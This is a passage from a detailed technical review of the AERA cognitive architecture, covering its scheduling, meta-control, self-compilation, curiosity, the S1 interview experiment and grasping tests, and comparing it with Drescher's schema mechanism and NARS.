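| Priority | 0.20 | 0.09 |

The robot works on the lift first, even though it is less likely to succeed and has a weaker model for the task. If it misses the lift, the goal expires and the jobs that serve it should drop out. Nivel and colleagues explain that urgency becomes zero at the deadline, although their formula as printed gives 1. They surely meant zero, because otherwise goals would be most urgent at their deadline, when it is too late to achieve them.

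A more serious problem arises if the robot also has a goal with a deadline 24 hours away. Urgency is relative to the longest time left, which is now 86,400 seconds, so both other goals have an urgency above 0.998. With the same likelihoods and utilities, the lift's priority rises to about 0.25, but the charger's rises to about 0.90. The robot now plans its trip to the charger first and may miss the lift, although neither task has changed. Designers could limit this effect by giving long-term goals short intervals and renewing them regularly.

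### Working with too little time

When there are more jobs than the processor can handle, low-priority jobs wait, and many of them expire before their turn comes. Long chains of inference tend to expire first, because their likelihood is low. So do jobs that involve unreliable models or have little relevance to current goals. The system ends up working on a few urgent matters for which it has good models, which Nivel and colleagues describe as "trading scope for efficiency".

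When the load eases, the system runs less valuable jobs, including more speculative ones. These jobs might lead to better models, which would save time later, and the system could spend that time on further speculation. Nivel and colleagues therefore expect such a system to alternate between scarcity and abundance instead of settling into a steady state.

Learning also competes for time. The system tracks the success rate of each class of predictions, and the priority of learning about a class depends on how far its current rate has fallen below its best so far. If predictions about doors used to succeed 90% of the time and now succeed 70%, the 20-point drop raises the priority of finding out why. For goals, an unexplained rise in the success rate triggers learning.

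Using the best rate so far as the benchmark can waste effort. Suppose the system predicts a coin toss and happens to be right the first time. Its best rate is then 100%, but its long-run rate will be about 50%. The formula therefore gives a permanent drop of about 0.5, and explaining that drop remains a high priority although there is nothing to learn.

Jobs that build new models also lose priority as they wait, and the system cancels them after a fixed time. If the limit is 60 seconds and the robot is busy for the whole minute after a surprise, it learns nothing from the surprise. This is a drawback of narrowing attention, because the system is often busiest when something unusual is happening.

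### Measuring and adjusting the workload

Overload can also distort what AERA learns about its own models. A separate set of threads checks every prediction at its deadline, but the jobs that gather the evidence wait in a queue, so AERA can record a failure against a good model because the evidence was late. The system needs information about its own workload to tell whether a failure came from a bad model or an overloaded processor.

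The executive measures several things for this purpose:

- how late, on average, the system carries out jobs that should run at a set time
- what percentage of all jobs it has cancelled
- the priority below which it has cancelled jobs of each kind, along with their urgency, the utility of their programs and the likelihood of their inputs

Meta-control is the use of such information to change how the system runs. When the measurements suggest congestion, there are four main remedies.

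AERA can raise the minimum likelihood that a fact, prediction or goal needs before any model may process it. This shortens chains of inference. If every model has a reliability of 0.9, a minimum of 0.5 allows chains of up to six models, and a minimum of 0.7 allows only three.

It can also raise the two reliability thresholds below which the executive silences and deletes models. This leaves fewer models active, but makes it harder for new ones to become active. A new model can be active after one success in one trial if the silencing threshold is 0.5, but needs three successes in a row if the threshold is 0.7.

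The system could also delete models it has not used for some time. But it might then lose important rules that it rarely needs, such as what to do when a fire alarm goes off.

Finally, AERA can lower the priority of a drive, which delays or cancels all the sub-goals that come from it. This reduces the load without changing the system's knowledge, but the owner gets less of what the machine is meant to provide.

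The executive's functions for changing its thresholds are available as commands, which models can use just as they use a command to move a hand. In principle, AERA could learn that raising the likelihood threshold reduces the number of cancelled jobs. It could then use that model backwards, from the goal of reducing cancelled jobs to the command that raises the threshold.

Nivel and colleagues also describe using one instance of AERA to control another. The first instance deals with the outside world. Its internal inputs serve as the second instance's sensor data, and its settings serve as the second instance's controls. The designers could give the second instance a drive such as keeping cancelled jobs below 5%, and it would learn how to do so with AERA's existing learning methods. The second instance needs its own computing power, however, and could also become overloaded.

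The usual methods include the heuristic of treating an earlier event as the cause of a later one. This heuristic is unreliable for congestion, which often eases by itself after a peak. If the second instance raised a threshold at every peak, the load would usually fall afterwards, and the instance would learn that the change worked whether or not it had helped.

It is unclear how well any of this works. Nivel and colleagues state that meta-control was implemented and operational in 2013, but their demonstrator did not use it. OpenAERA's *Welcome to AERA* still describes priority scheduling as central to the design, but the project's checklist of functions does not include meta-control.

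### Compiling routine sequences

A system can also use records of its own operation to find sequences of models that it uses repeatedly. The executive normally interprets models one at a time, which is flexible but slow. Nivel and colleagues propose that AERA replace well-tried sequences with equivalent machine code, which would run faster but be harder to change.

In *Resource-Bounded Machines are Motivated to be Effective, Efficient, and Curious* (2013), Steunebrink, Koutník and colleagues compare this to learning to tie shoelaces. A beginner who understands the method may still need ten seconds to tie a knot, and getting down to three takes practice rather than more knowledge. A robot can likewise save time by finding a better sequence of actions or by carrying out the same sequence faster. Compiling helps with the same sequence. It can't make a slow motor turn faster, but it could benefit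 the many robots that take longer to choose an action than to perform it.

According to its developers, AERA looks for chains of models that are useful and reliable, generates C++ code that does the same computation, compiles it and links it into the running program. It moves the original models from working memory to disk. If the compiled version starts to malfunction, the system can retrieve the originals and refine them.

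Compiling takes time, so it is worthwhile only for sequences that the system uses often. If it takes 30 seconds of processor time and saves 20 milliseconds per run, the system recovers that time after 1,500 runs. The compiled code is also a black box, so the system would presumably lose the records of the individual models inside it and could no longer learn when each one works. If a floor surface changes and a compiled walking routine starts to fail, the system would first have to bring back the separate models to find out which of them is at fault.

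Steunebrink and colleagues say AERA already performs self-compilation, but later the same year Nivel and colleagues still list its use among their plans. Neither group reports a measured speed-up, and the OpenAERA checklist has no entry for self-compilation.

### Using a self-model to decide what to explore

AERA compiles only knowledge that has proved reliable, so it has a reason to test knowledge that is still uncertain. This is how Steunebrink and colleagues connect self-compilation with curiosity. They start from the fact that every real machine has limited energy, time and input. Input counts as a resource because a machine can't observe everything at once. A machine should be motivated to use less of all three. Using less input means describing the same observations more compactly, which they equate with learning, and curiosity is the drive to do so.

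This idea of curiosity comes from Jürgen Schmidhuber, one of the paper's co-authors. A machine receives an internal reward in proportion to how quickly its description of its observations is shrinking. For example, if it discovers a pattern that cuts the description of some sensor data from 1,000 bits to 700, it is rewarded for the 300 bits saved. It receives nothing for random noise, because the description never gets shorter, or for a familiar pattern, because it has already compressed it. The coin toss that keeps AERA's learning priority high would therefore soon become uninteresting.

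Steunebrink and colleagues acknowledge that AERA has no method of exploration, but argue that it already has the components for one. It keeps a confidence value for each model, and a model whose value is changing quickly is worth testing. AERA can test the model by making its left pattern a goal and checking whether the right pattern follows. It would then delete the model if it failed, or compile it if it passed.

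Such a test is an intervention, so it could expose false causes like the door chime. But the timing matters, because the chime model's reliability changes less with each success. It rises from 0.50 to 0.67 over its first two successful predictions, but by only 0.0001 between the 99th and 100th. A robot that didn't test the model early would probably never choose to, and would have good reason to compile it.

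The proposed criterion also would not prompt the delivery robot to retry the ramp it has avoided since getting new wheels, because an estimate that gets no new data looks stable. A criterion based on how long ago the robot last tried the ramp, or on how few attempts it has made since its repair, would be more likely to make it try again.

Exploration also takes time and can be dangerous, so Steunebrink and colleagues divide a machine's activity into work, play and dream. While it works, the machine uses what it already knows. It may learn from surprises if it has processing power to spare, but it doesn't explore. During play, it runs experiments. It plays when it has no goals left or doesn't know how to achieve them, with a person nearby to stop it if necessary. When nobody can supervise it, the machine disconnects from its surroundings and "dreams": it processes the surprises it stored earlier,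 compiles reliable models and plans experiments for the next day. These stored surprises would at least partly make up for the lessons that AERA otherwise loses when it is busy.

The three activities can overlap in principle, but a machine will rarely have the resources to do them all at once. Even looking for models to test or compile takes time, and Steunebrink and colleagues consider scheduling these tasks a challenge in itself. Their scheme also limits what a machine would learn on the job. It could learn from whatever happened during its deliveries, but it would retry the ramp only between them, when a failure would not delay a parcel and somebody would be there to free the machine.

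## What have the experiments with AERA shown?

In 2013, Nivel and colleagues tested AERA with a system called S1, which watched two people talk and then took the place of one of them. The researchers chose conversation because it combines speech, gesture and movement and depends so much on timing, not because they were trying to build an artificial interviewer.

The two people met in a simulated video conference, where they saw each other as avatars across a desk with objects on it. Motion sensors tracked their heads and arms, and microphones recorded their speech. S1 received the coordinates of labelled body parts, words from a commercial speech recogniser, and measurements of pitch and silence, so it did not have to interpret raw video or sound.

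In one experiment, an interviewer asked an interviewee to pick up cubes and spheres and put them elsewhere, and the interviewee did so without speaking. In the other, the interviewer asked about six objects, including a glass bottle and a newspaper, and the interviewee talked about their materials and the costs and benefits of recycling them.

| | Moving objects | Recycling interview |
|---|---|---|
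| Vocabulary | about a dozen words | 100 words |
| Time S1 spent watching | about 2.5 minutes | about 20 hours |
| Turns it watched | about 17 | about 8,000 |
| Errors found when it took part | 0 | 0 |

Besides commands, models and categories, the seed gave S1 a few top-level goals. One was to please the interviewer, which the designers defined as getting a "thank you" or a new question. For the recycling interview, they added models that rewarded the interviewer for getting the interviewee to speak, and the interviewee for speaking. S1 received no grammar or list of allowed sentences for this interview, but the designers restricted the speech recogniser to the 100 words because it kept reporting words that nobody had said.

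S1 watched until it could accurately predict all the main types of event, and then played each role with a human partner. In the object-moving task, it had learned that it could get a cube moved by asking, without touching the cube, and that the word "there" goes with a pointing gesture. S1 interpreted the word "it" as the object with the highest priority in its job queue, which was the target of its most valuable current goal. Nivel and colleagues report that in the recycling interview, S1 put words in the right order, gave appropriate answers, looked and pointed at the right objects, and avoided interruptions and long pauses.

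### How the researchers looked for errors

Nivel and colleagues checked videos of the conversations and also ran a t-pattern analysis, a statistical method for finding sequences of events that recur with similar timing. If an interviewee repeatedly puts an object down and the interviewer says "thank you" about a second later, the software finds that the interval between the two events varies less than chance would explain. It then treats the pair as a single event and looks for other events that regularly come before or after it, building long patterns from short ones.

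Experienced coders first labelled the events in a frame-by-frame record of each conversation. The analysis then compared three situations: two people talking, S1 interviewing a person, and a person interviewing S1. The most frequent pattern in the recycling interviews was a question followed by an answer, with similar timing in all three. The software also found a set of patterns, containing 49 events, that occurred in the same order and at similar intervals in every situation. These patterns covered 77% of the total time. Some patterns in the conversations between two people were more complex, a difference that Nivel and colleagues attribute to S1's smaller range of behaviour.

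This is good evidence that S1 had learned the rhythm of the conversations. But the analysis doesn't measure whether answers are correct. A system that answered every question about glass with a fact about paper could produce the same question-and-answer pattern if it spoke at the right time. The finding that S1 made no mistakes in what it said or did therefore depends on the videos. Nivel and colleagues list the behaviour they expected, but report no scoring rules or independent judges.

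They also give the length of S1's sessions instead of its number of turns. The object-moving videos lasted only a few minutes. If S1 took 17 turns in one of them, it would have had about a 1 in 20 chance of making no mistakes even if its true error rate was one turn in six. The recycling sessions are stronger evidence because they lasted tens of minutes each. If turns averaged nine seconds, as in the original interviews, half an hour would contain 200 turns. If half of these were S1's and none contained an error, its true error rate was probably below 3%.

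### The slow speaker

S1's zero errors are impressive, but they leave no room to show improvement. AERA is meant to keep learning while it works, but S1's reported learning came from watching, before it took over. A test of learning on the job would change the task after S1 took over and measure how quickly it adapted.

Nivel and colleagues came closest to such a test when they set a time limit on the interview. S1 watched the human interviewer interrupt the interviewee as the limit approached. When S1 later took over as interviewer, the interviewee deliberately spent longer than usual on the first questions, which S1 had never seen anyone do. S1 predicted that the interview would overrun and that its goals would fail, so it interrupted.

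This is the best evidence in the report that S1 was pursuing a goal and not just imitating people. It had seen interruptions before, but it had to work out for itself that a slow start called for one. Still, a much simpler rule, such as "interrupt when time is short", might have produced the same behaviour. Repeating the interview with the same slow speaker and a longer time limit would have helped to tell these explanations apart, since a system that was predicting an overrun should then have let the speaker finish. Nivel and colleagues describe only one case, without this comparison.

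### What the design left out

S1 watched two of its own developers and later conversed with one of them. The developers knew what the system was meant to learn and tried not to make mistakes, though they made a few because the conversations were live and unscripted. Nivel and colleagues argue that S1's skills would carry over to a wider audience, because the participants were not trained actors and never repeated their actions exactly. That is a reasonable argument that S1 was not replaying recorded movements, but much weaker evidence that it could handle strangers, who might mumble, change the subject or use a word outside its 100-word vocabulary.

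It is also unclear how far S1 went beyond the sentences it had heard. Many of the developers' sentences were self-contained facts, such as that glass is made by melting minerals together. S1 could have answered well by learning to match each question with a suitable fact, which is useful but much easier than composing a new answer. The report gives no count of the correct sentences S1 produced that neither developer had said.

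Nivel and colleagues did not give the same task to a rival system. They did compare S1's timing with that of Gandalf, an earlier conversational agent, and found S1 closer to the pace of human conversation. But they think Gandalf was slower largely because of delays in components such as its speech recogniser, so the comparison is weak evidence about learning. They also did not remove parts of S1 to see which ones it needed, for example by replacing its priority scheduling with a simple queue or stopping it from learning conditions on its rules. Without such tests, it is hard to say how much of the success came from AERA's particular design and how much from the seed and the well-prepared inputs.

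Between the two experiments, the vocabulary grew about eightfold, while the observation time grew 480-fold. Nivel and colleagues attribute this to the number of ways the words could combine into sentences. Two data points don't establish a trend, especially as the tasks also differed in other ways. But if the pattern held, another eightfold increase in vocabulary would require 9,600 hours of observation, or 400 days without a break. The report states that the work was too recent to assess whether the design scales, and that a claim of self-improvement in general would require showing that it does.

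Nivel and colleagues also acknowledge that the system learns only from surprises, which may account for some of those 20 hours. S1 could not ask for an example of a sentence it found difficult, so it had to wait until a developer happened to say something that contradicted its predictions.

### No test of meta-control

The largest gap in the evidence concerns the machine's model of itself. AERA's meta-control was working by 2013, but S1 did not use it, so S1's success is not evidence that a machine can work better by modelling its own computation.

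S1 did use a simpler kind of self-knowledge. It learned when its own rules applied, for example that moving an object requires grasping it first, and its interpretation of the word "it" depended on its own priorities. But S1 didn't change how it allocated its time or memory in either case. To test that ability, the researchers could have given S1 more input than it could process, then compared the number of missed deadlines with meta-control on and off.

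### Grasping new shapes

More recent experiments have used OpenAERA to control a simulated robot arm. Sheikhlar and Thórisson used the arm to test their method of extending old rules to new objects. They first taught OpenAERA to pick up a small cube by opening the gripper slightly and a large cube by opening it wide. From these lessons, OpenAERA learned two rules that applied only to cubes.

The arm then had to pick up a large sphere, a small sphere and a large cylinder. The large sphere met three of the four conditions on the large-cube rule, so AERA created a new rule without the shape condition, with a starting confidence of 0.75. The wide grip worked, and the new rule's confidence rose. AERA extended the small-cube rule in a similar way for the small sphere. By the time the arm reached the cylinder, AERA had a rule for large objects of any shape and could use it directly.

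The experiment shows that the method works in a simple case, but not that the system can in general find out which properties matter. The simulation supplied labels such as "small" and "cube", so the system did not have to recognise size or shape from images. The new objects also differed from the old ones in just the property that was irrelevant to the grip, so dropping the mismatched condition was bound to help. With a medium-sized cube, the mismatch would have been in size. Each of the original rules would then have matched on three conditions out of four, and the scores would not have favoured either grip.

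### A misleading resemblance

Sheikhlar's doctoral thesis at Reykjavik University, *Autonomous Causal Generalization* (2024), describes a second grasping experiment in which the method first gets the answer wrong. The lessons involved a small grey block, long and rectangular, and a large blue sphere. The arm had to turn its hand to align with the block before picking it up, but it didn't need to do this for the sphere, which is the same from every side.

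The next object was a large blue block. It needed the same treatment as the grey one, but it had the size and colour of the sphere. OpenAERA came up with two plans:

| Plan | Learned from | Matching conditions | Starting confidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grab directly | Blue sphere | 7 of 8 | 0.875 | Failed |
| Turn the hand, then grab | Grey block | 6 of 8 | 0.75 | Succeeded |

The system tried the direct grab first because that plan was shorter and had the higher confidence. When the grab failed, the system built an exception that blocks the direct grab if the object is rectangular and the hand is at a different angle. It then carried out the other plan. With a third block, the arm turned its hand straight away, and with a cylinder it went back to grabbing directly, which worked.

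In some ways this is a better test than the one with cubes and spheres, because the system had to recover from its own mistake. It recovered after one failure and did not repeat the mistake the next time. The exception was also narrow enough that the system could still grab the cylinder directly.

However, the experiment also exposes a weakness in the starting confidence. The figure of 0.875 is the share of conditions that match, not the chance of success, and colour counts for as much as shape. Suppose the designers had recorded two more properties, such as texture and temperature, and the blue block had shared both with the sphere and neither with the grey block. The scores would then have been 9/10 for the plan that fails and 6/10 for the one that works, even though the task was the same. The number is therefore a rough guide to which plan to try first. That is good enough in a simulation,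 where a failed grasp does no harm, but a delivery robot that treated the number as a probability might take an expensive risk.

Sheikhlar also compares AERA with NARS, the reasoning system that Pei Wang designed to work with insufficient knowledge and resources. He gave typed statements about a cube and a sphere to an implementation called OpenNARS for Applications and examined how it revised its beliefs about which objects it could pick up. NARS needed several failures before it gave up an overly general rule, whereas AERA restricted one after a single failure. Sheikhlar concludes that AERA's approach makes planning faster and more efficient.

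The comparison doesn't establish this, because the two systems did different tasks. OpenNARS never controlled the simulated arm, and the thesis reports no common measure such as the number of attempts or the time taken. Reacting to a single failure also helps mainly when failures are informative. If a gripper slips at random one time in ten, a system that learns an exception from every slip will learn many false ones, and the approach that waits for more evidence may do better.

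### An experiment on causes, outside AERA

Sheikhlar's thesis also includes a test of learning by intervention, which AERA would need in order to avoid mistakes like the one about the door chime. Four simulated robots had to meet at one point. A conventional statistical model of their movements contained false links, such as one robot's position appearing to affect another's. To find these links, a learning program changed only one starting position or command at a time. If the change made no difference to another robot's position, the program removed the link between that position and what it had changed.

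In the resulting model, each robot's position correctly depended only on its previous position and its own commands. The model then predicted movement around a circular path, a new task, with much less error than the statistical model. This supports the idea that deliberate interventions produce knowledge that transfers to new tasks. But the program assumed a simple linear form for the robots' motion. Sheikhlar also tested it separately because nobody had yet built it into OpenAERA, so the results support a possible direction for AERA rather than showing what it can already do.

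The three academics who assessed the thesis judged it a substantial step towards autonomous systems. They added, as a minor remark, that its examples could have been "a bit more complex and diverse". Sheikhlar leaves larger environments, longer chains of causes and physical robots to future work.

### The state of the public code

Eberding, Thompson and Thórisson (2024) also extend AERA's planning in *Argument-Driven Planning & Autonomous Explanation Generation*. They propose that the system treat a plan as a claim and look for arguments against it. In their example, a thirsty agent on its way to a water hole notices a dark shape on the path and remembers seeing a snake nearby. A snake would defeat the plan, so the agent throws a stone to see whether the shape moves. If it stays still, the agent carries on without making a new plan from scratch.

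This would add something S1 lacked, since the stone is thrown to get information. But the water hole illustrates the reasoning and is not a measured result. The method also relies on working backwards from states that the system is meant to prevent, and the public code for this seems to be incomplete.

OpenAERA's checklist covers 37 functions. The page has no date, but as of 2 May 2026, 26 of them had at least one tick and 11 had none. A tick doesn't always mean that somebody has demonstrated the function, because the project also gives ticks for code comments and documentation. Sheikhlar's experiments show several of the ticked functions in use, including learning from a change of state, learning an exception from a failed prediction, and reasoning backwards from a goal to a command.

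Five of the unticked functions concern states to prevent, and another would settle conflicts between predictions that something will and won't happen. Also unticked is a function that was central to the 2013 design, focusing on inputs that matter to current goals and predictions. This omission matters little for an arm with a few labelled objects in front of it, but a robot in a busy corridor would have to ignore far more inputs.

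Evidence from the past two years is sparse. OpenAERA's *Publications*, a list of the project's key papers, has no entry later than 2023. The only AERA experiments listed under its evaluation heading are in two 2014 papers on learning language and communication. The list is incomplete, since it omits the 2024 work on grasping and planning. For 2025, the online bibliography *Kristinn R. Thórisson* includes a paper comparing NARS with language models on historical census records and another on what a machine would need for engineering design. Neither title suggests a new test of AERA.

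## How do other reasoning architectures learn from experience?

Before AERA, Gary Drescher's *Made-up minds* (1989), an MIT thesis that became a book in 1991, described a simulated infant that builds its knowledge out of small rules it can check. The infant starts with almost no knowledge and works out what its own actions do. Pei Wang's NARS, like AERA, assumes that its knowledge and resources are insufficient, but it treats learning as a form of logical inference. Both designs differ from AERA in areas where AERA looks weak, such as its handling of hidden causes, its slow unlearning and its use of a single number to rate a rule.

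### An infant in a grid

Drescher based his program, the schema mechanism, on Jean Piaget's theory that babies build their understanding of the world by acting on it. The program controls a simulated infant in a world of seven by seven squares that also contains two movable objects. Its ten actions are moving its one hand or its gaze one step in any of four directions, and closing or opening the hand. About 140 on/off signals, called items, indicate things like where the hand is, what lies in each part of the visual field and whether anything is touching the hand. The program starts with no information about which items relate to which actions.

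It stores what it learns as schemas, each made up of a context, an action and a result. For example:

object touching the fingers / grasp / hand holding something

This schema predicts that if the infant grasps when an object is touching its fingers, it will end up holding something, but the schema isn't an instruction to grasp.

Ramstad, an MIT student who rebuilt the program from Drescher's descriptions, explains how such a schema forms in *A Constructivist Approach to Artificial Intelligence Reexamined* (1993). At the start, each action has a bare schema with no context or result. The program compares how often each item switches on after a grasp with how often it does so after other actions. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20 of 1,000 grasps leave the hand holding something and none of 9,000 other actions do. The program then creates the schema "grasp → hand holding something" because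 the result is much more frequent after a grasp than after other actions, even though only 2% of grasps succeed.

The program then looks for items that make this result more likely. Suppose an object was touching the fingers before 25 of the 1,000 grasps, and all 20 successes were among those 25. The success rate is then 80% with the touch and zero without it, so the program creates a more specific schema with the touch as its context. From then on, it excludes trials covered by the new schema when evaluating the older one, so that it can find other conditions that make success more likely.

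Ramstad ran his version 20 times with different random numbers. It produced the general schema for picking things up in 19 runs, and in 18 of those it later added the touch. In nine runs it also learned that the hand should be open before a grasp if it is to end up closed. This matters because a closed hand in this world opens by itself after three time steps, so a grasp with a hand that is already closed can end with the hand open.

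### Items for things out of sight

The infant can see only part of its world at once, and none of its original items can represent an object that is out of view. Drescher solved this by letting the program invent new items.

A schema might predict that looking at a certain spot will bring one of the objects into view. The object moves among four positions, so the schema works only about a quarter of the time. But the object moves only once every 200 time steps on average. If the infant sees the object at the spot, looks away and looks back ten steps later, the object will still be there about 95% of the time. The program therefore also tracks how often each schema succeeds if it succeeded the last time. When a schema is unreliable overall but usually succeeds again after a success, the program creates a synthetic item, which is on when the schema would succeed if the infant tried it.

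The item starts as a prediction about one of the program's own schemas, but in practice it means "the object is there", whether or not the infant is looking. In *A Mechanism for Early Piagetian Learning*, Drescher (1987) stresses that such states "are not mere logical combinations" of those already represented, and sketches how they could lead an infant to recognise that objects persist when it can't perceive them.

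The program switches a synthetic item on or off when it gets evidence, keeps it in that state for as long as the state usually lasts, and then marks it as unknown.

Suppose the delivery robot's success rate of 0.6 on the ramp came from always succeeding when the ramp was dry and always failing when it was wet. The last attempt would then be a much better guide to the next one than the average, and a synthetic item could stand for dryness even though the robot can't sense water. After a long gap the item would become unknown, which would at least mark the robot's information as stale. AERA's reliability figure has no equivalent of this.

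### What the infant learned

Drescher's program ran for about a day on more than 4,000 processors of a parallel computer. It learned how to move the hand and the gaze between neighbouring positions, how to bring an object to the centre of the visual field to see its details, and where the hand would appear after a movement. It also built what Drescher called composite actions, which reach a goal through whatever chain of schemas looks reliable at the time. With these, it learned to touch an object it could see. Its synthetic items came to map the objects it could touch and those it could see. It linked the two maps, so when an object was at the infant's fingertips, the program could predict where to look for it.

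Ramstad sorted Drescher's results into 22 categories, of which he could test 12, and his runs confirmed 11. In a typical run, for instance, the program learned about 80% of the possible links between neighbouring hand positions. The twelfth category consisted of schemas predicting that the hand or gaze would leave its current position. None appeared in the exact form he was looking for, although many simpler versions did.

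He could not test the other ten because he had not fully implemented composite actions. These are the most interesting ones, including the maps of unseen objects. The evidence that the infant learned about persisting objects therefore comes from Drescher's own runs, one for the thesis and one for the book. According to Ramstad, neither work reports how well the infant pursued goals.

The program also never deletes a schema. Ramstad set limits of 3,600 schemas and 200 combinations of items, and 18 of his 20 runs hit one of them before 10,000 time steps. A machine that has to keep learning for years could not work like this.

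Later researchers kept the basic structure and changed much of the rest. *The Construction of Reality in an AI* (Johnston, 2023) reviews several decades of such systems. One of them, introduced by Perotto and colleagues in 2007, uses synthetic elements to represent hidden properties in environments that are only partly predictable. The agent in *An intrinsically-motivated schema mechanism to model and simulate emergent cognition* (Georgeon and Ritter, 2011) has inborn preferences, which give it reasons to act from the beginning, and it learns sequences of behaviour organised in a hierarchy. *Schema Mechanisms 2.0 for Developmental Artificial Intelligence* (Georgeon and colleagues, 2025) returns to this approach.

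### Two numbers for one belief

NARS stands for Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System. Wang, Li and Hammer (2018), in *Self in NARS, an AGI System*, describe how it stores beliefs as statements in a formal language, such as "robin → bird" for "a robin is a kind of bird". No belief is final. A statement's truth value measures how far the system's experience supports it, and consists of two numbers:

frequency = positive evidence / total evidence

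confidence = total evidence / (total evidence + *k*)

The constant *k* is at least 1, and Wang and colleagues use 1 as the default. Frequency is the success rate so far. Confidence measures how much evidence that rate is based on, and so how stable it should be as more evidence comes in. If the delivery robot has crossed the ramp in six of ten attempts, the belief that it can cross has a frequency of 0.6 and a confidence of 10/11, or 0.91. With 60 successes in 100 attempts, the frequency is still 0.6, but the confidence rises to 0.99.

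Multiplying the two numbers cancels out the total evidence:

frequency × confidence = positive evidence / (total evidence + *k*)

With *k* set to 1, this is AERA's formula for reliability. AERA therefore rates its models by the product of the two numbers that NARS keeps separate, so models with very different records can get the same rating.

| Record | Frequency | Confidence | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
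| 1 success in 1 trial | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 in 5 | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| 50 in 99 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.50 |

A rule with the first record is promising and needs more tests, while one with the last is right about half the time, and another test would add almost nothing. An untested rule and a rule that has failed 100 times out of 100 both score zero, although the second is an excellent guide to what will not happen. AERA still has both counts, because it needs them to update its reliability figure, but it silences and deletes models on the basis of the merged number.

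Keeping frequency and confidence separate also helps with unlearning. Evidence in NARS accumulates by default, so an old belief is as slow to change as an old model in AERA. Wang and colleagues therefore include an operation that lets the system doubt a belief by lowering its confidence. Suppose a belief rests on 900 successes in 1,000 trials. If the system lowers the confidence from 0.999 to 0.9, the belief keeps its frequency of 0.9 but carries the weight of only nine trials. It then takes eight straight failures, rather than about 800, to bring the frequency below 0.5. Lowering AERA's single number would instead imply that the rule fails more often. The difficulty is knowing when to doubt a belief, which NARS has to learn from experience. Wang and colleagues give no example of it doing so. Ramstad's version of the schema mechanism takes a simpler approach and always gives recent trials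 more weight.

When NARS generalises from one example or infers a likely explanation, the confidence of the conclusion can't exceed 1/(1 + *k*), which is 0.5 at the default setting. It reaches stronger conclusions by pooling many weak ones that rest on separate evidence.

NARS also has limited memory, so it gives every concept, task and belief a priority and drops the lowest-priority item when a store is full. It chooses what to process next at random, with higher-priority items more likely to be chosen. A minor job that would expire in AERA's queue therefore has some chance of being processed early in NARS, but this occasionally delays an urgent one.

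### A concept called SELF

AERA has no single place for knowledge about itself, whereas NARS has a built-in concept named SELF. Wang and colleagues describe its starting point as "*I* am whatever I can do and feel", because at first SELF contains only the operations the system can perform, such as opening a door, and the ways it can sense things.

The SELF concept grows because NARS represents its own actions in the same form as those of other agents. "I open door 1" and "John opens door 1" differ only in who acts. As the system learns when an operation works and what follows from it, those beliefs become part of SELF, along with beliefs about its relations to objects and other agents. Wang and colleagues set no limit on how far the concept can change, and don't expect it to settle on a "true self".

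Some of this knowledge concerns NARS's own reasoning. In each working cycle, the system registers which concept it selected and which conclusions came from which premises, much as AERA records the runs of its models. It can use these traces to answer questions about where its conclusions came from. It doesn't attend to most of its processing, because attending to all of it would use up the resources it needs for its tasks. Its inference rules, memory routines and set of mental operations stay fixed. Wang and colleagues consider deeper self-modification unrealistic, because a system with limited knowledge can't be sure that rewriting itself would improve it.

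Short examples in OpenNARS, a public version of the system, demonstrate the concept. In one, NARS receives the statements that Michael sells a car and that Michael then gets rich. It derives the belief that people who sell a car get rich, with a confidence of 0.31. When given the goal of being rich, it puts SELF in Michael's place and derives the goal of selling a car. In another example, NARS receives the statements "I am a robot" and "I pick up trash", along with a question about which two things characterise the system. It combines the two statements into one answer. In a third, the system runs away from a wolf, registers that it is fairly satisfied, and later answers that running away from a nearby wolf is a way to be satisfied.

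These examples show that the machinery works, but not that it makes the system better at anything. The researchers typed in nearly all the facts, including that running away from a wolf prevents injury. The robot that picks up trash did not learn its facts by observing itself. Wang and colleagues also did not compare NARS with a version that lacked the SELF concept, which would be the obvious way to test their view that a general-purpose system benefits from one.

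The car example shows that a system can learn from what happens to others if it describes itself and them in the same terms. The risk is that it will overlook differences that matter. If the worn delivery robot watched a new one cross the ramp, it would infer that it could cross too. Its low confidence in that inference offers some protection, since a few failures of its own would outweigh what it had seen the other robot do.

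Hammer (2022), in *Reasoning-Learning Systems Based on Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System Theory*, argues for NARS-based systems that adapt without a fixed end point and stay within strict computing limits so they can respond in real time. The 2025 comparison with language models on census records applied NARS to a very different kind of problem.

### Time, causes and the moment of learning

| | AERA | Schema mechanism | NARS |
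|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Intervals in microseconds | Steps, one per basic action | Order of events, plus intervals counted in working cycles |
| Evidence for a cause | One event comes before another | A result is more common after one action than after others | One event comes before another |
| Self-representation | Records of its rules and workload | Learned links between positions of its hand and gaze | A concept that collects beliefs about the system |
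| What triggers learning | A surprise | Statistics from every action | Any step of reasoning |

AERA treats time the most precisely, which mattered in the interviews, where S1 had to avoid long pauses. Temple University's *NARS as an AGI*, a set of lecture notes, explains that NARS gets a "personal sense of time" by using its working cycle as a clock. This is convenient, but it makes what NARS learns about intervals depend on the speed of its computer. If NARS learned that a door opens 2,000 cycles after a chime and each cycle then took twice as long, the door would open after only 1,000 cycles.

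AERA and NARS infer causes with the same heuristic, which Wang and colleagues admit often leads to mistakes. The schema mechanism has better evidence, at least about the effects of its own actions. Ramstad's version picks every action at random, so each one is a small experiment. If the robot that hears the door chime worked this way, it would find that the door opens no more often after it plays its recording than after any other action, so it would not conclude that the recording opens the door.

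A schema's context still captures only correlations. The robot could learn that if it waits just after a chime has sounded, the door opens. It would also know that playing the recording produces a chime. Chaining these two schemas gives a plan for opening the door, but the plan doesn't work. Random trials would gradually lower the reliability of the schema that predicts the door will open, but a robot with parcels to deliver can't act at random for long.

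The designs also differ in how much evidence they need before they learn. AERA can build a rule from one surprise. NARS has no separate learning stage. *A Unified Model of Reasoning and Learning* (Wang, 2021) describes reasoning and learning as two aspects of the same process, so a single observation can produce a new belief, though a weak one. In Ramstad's program, adding a condition to a schema takes at least fifteen trials, of which at least seven must be failures. This protects it from learning coincidences, such as the passing lorry. But if the delivery robot needed seven failures to learn that it can't cross the ramp when the ramp is wet, it would lose more than four and a half hours, at 40 minutes per failure.

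## How do robots and neural networks learn models of themselves?

A robot needs fewer trials if it chooses them well. In 2006, researchers at Cornell University tested this on a four-legged robot. It had 16 movements to infer the layout of its body, and another 16 to work out what had changed when part of a leg came off.

The robot had eight motorised joints and two sensors that measured the tilt of its main body. The researchers gave it a physics simulator and eight limb parts, but no information about how the parts fitted together. The parts could form four legs, one long chain or any other flat arrangement.

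### Choosing the most informative movement

The robot's program went through the following steps:

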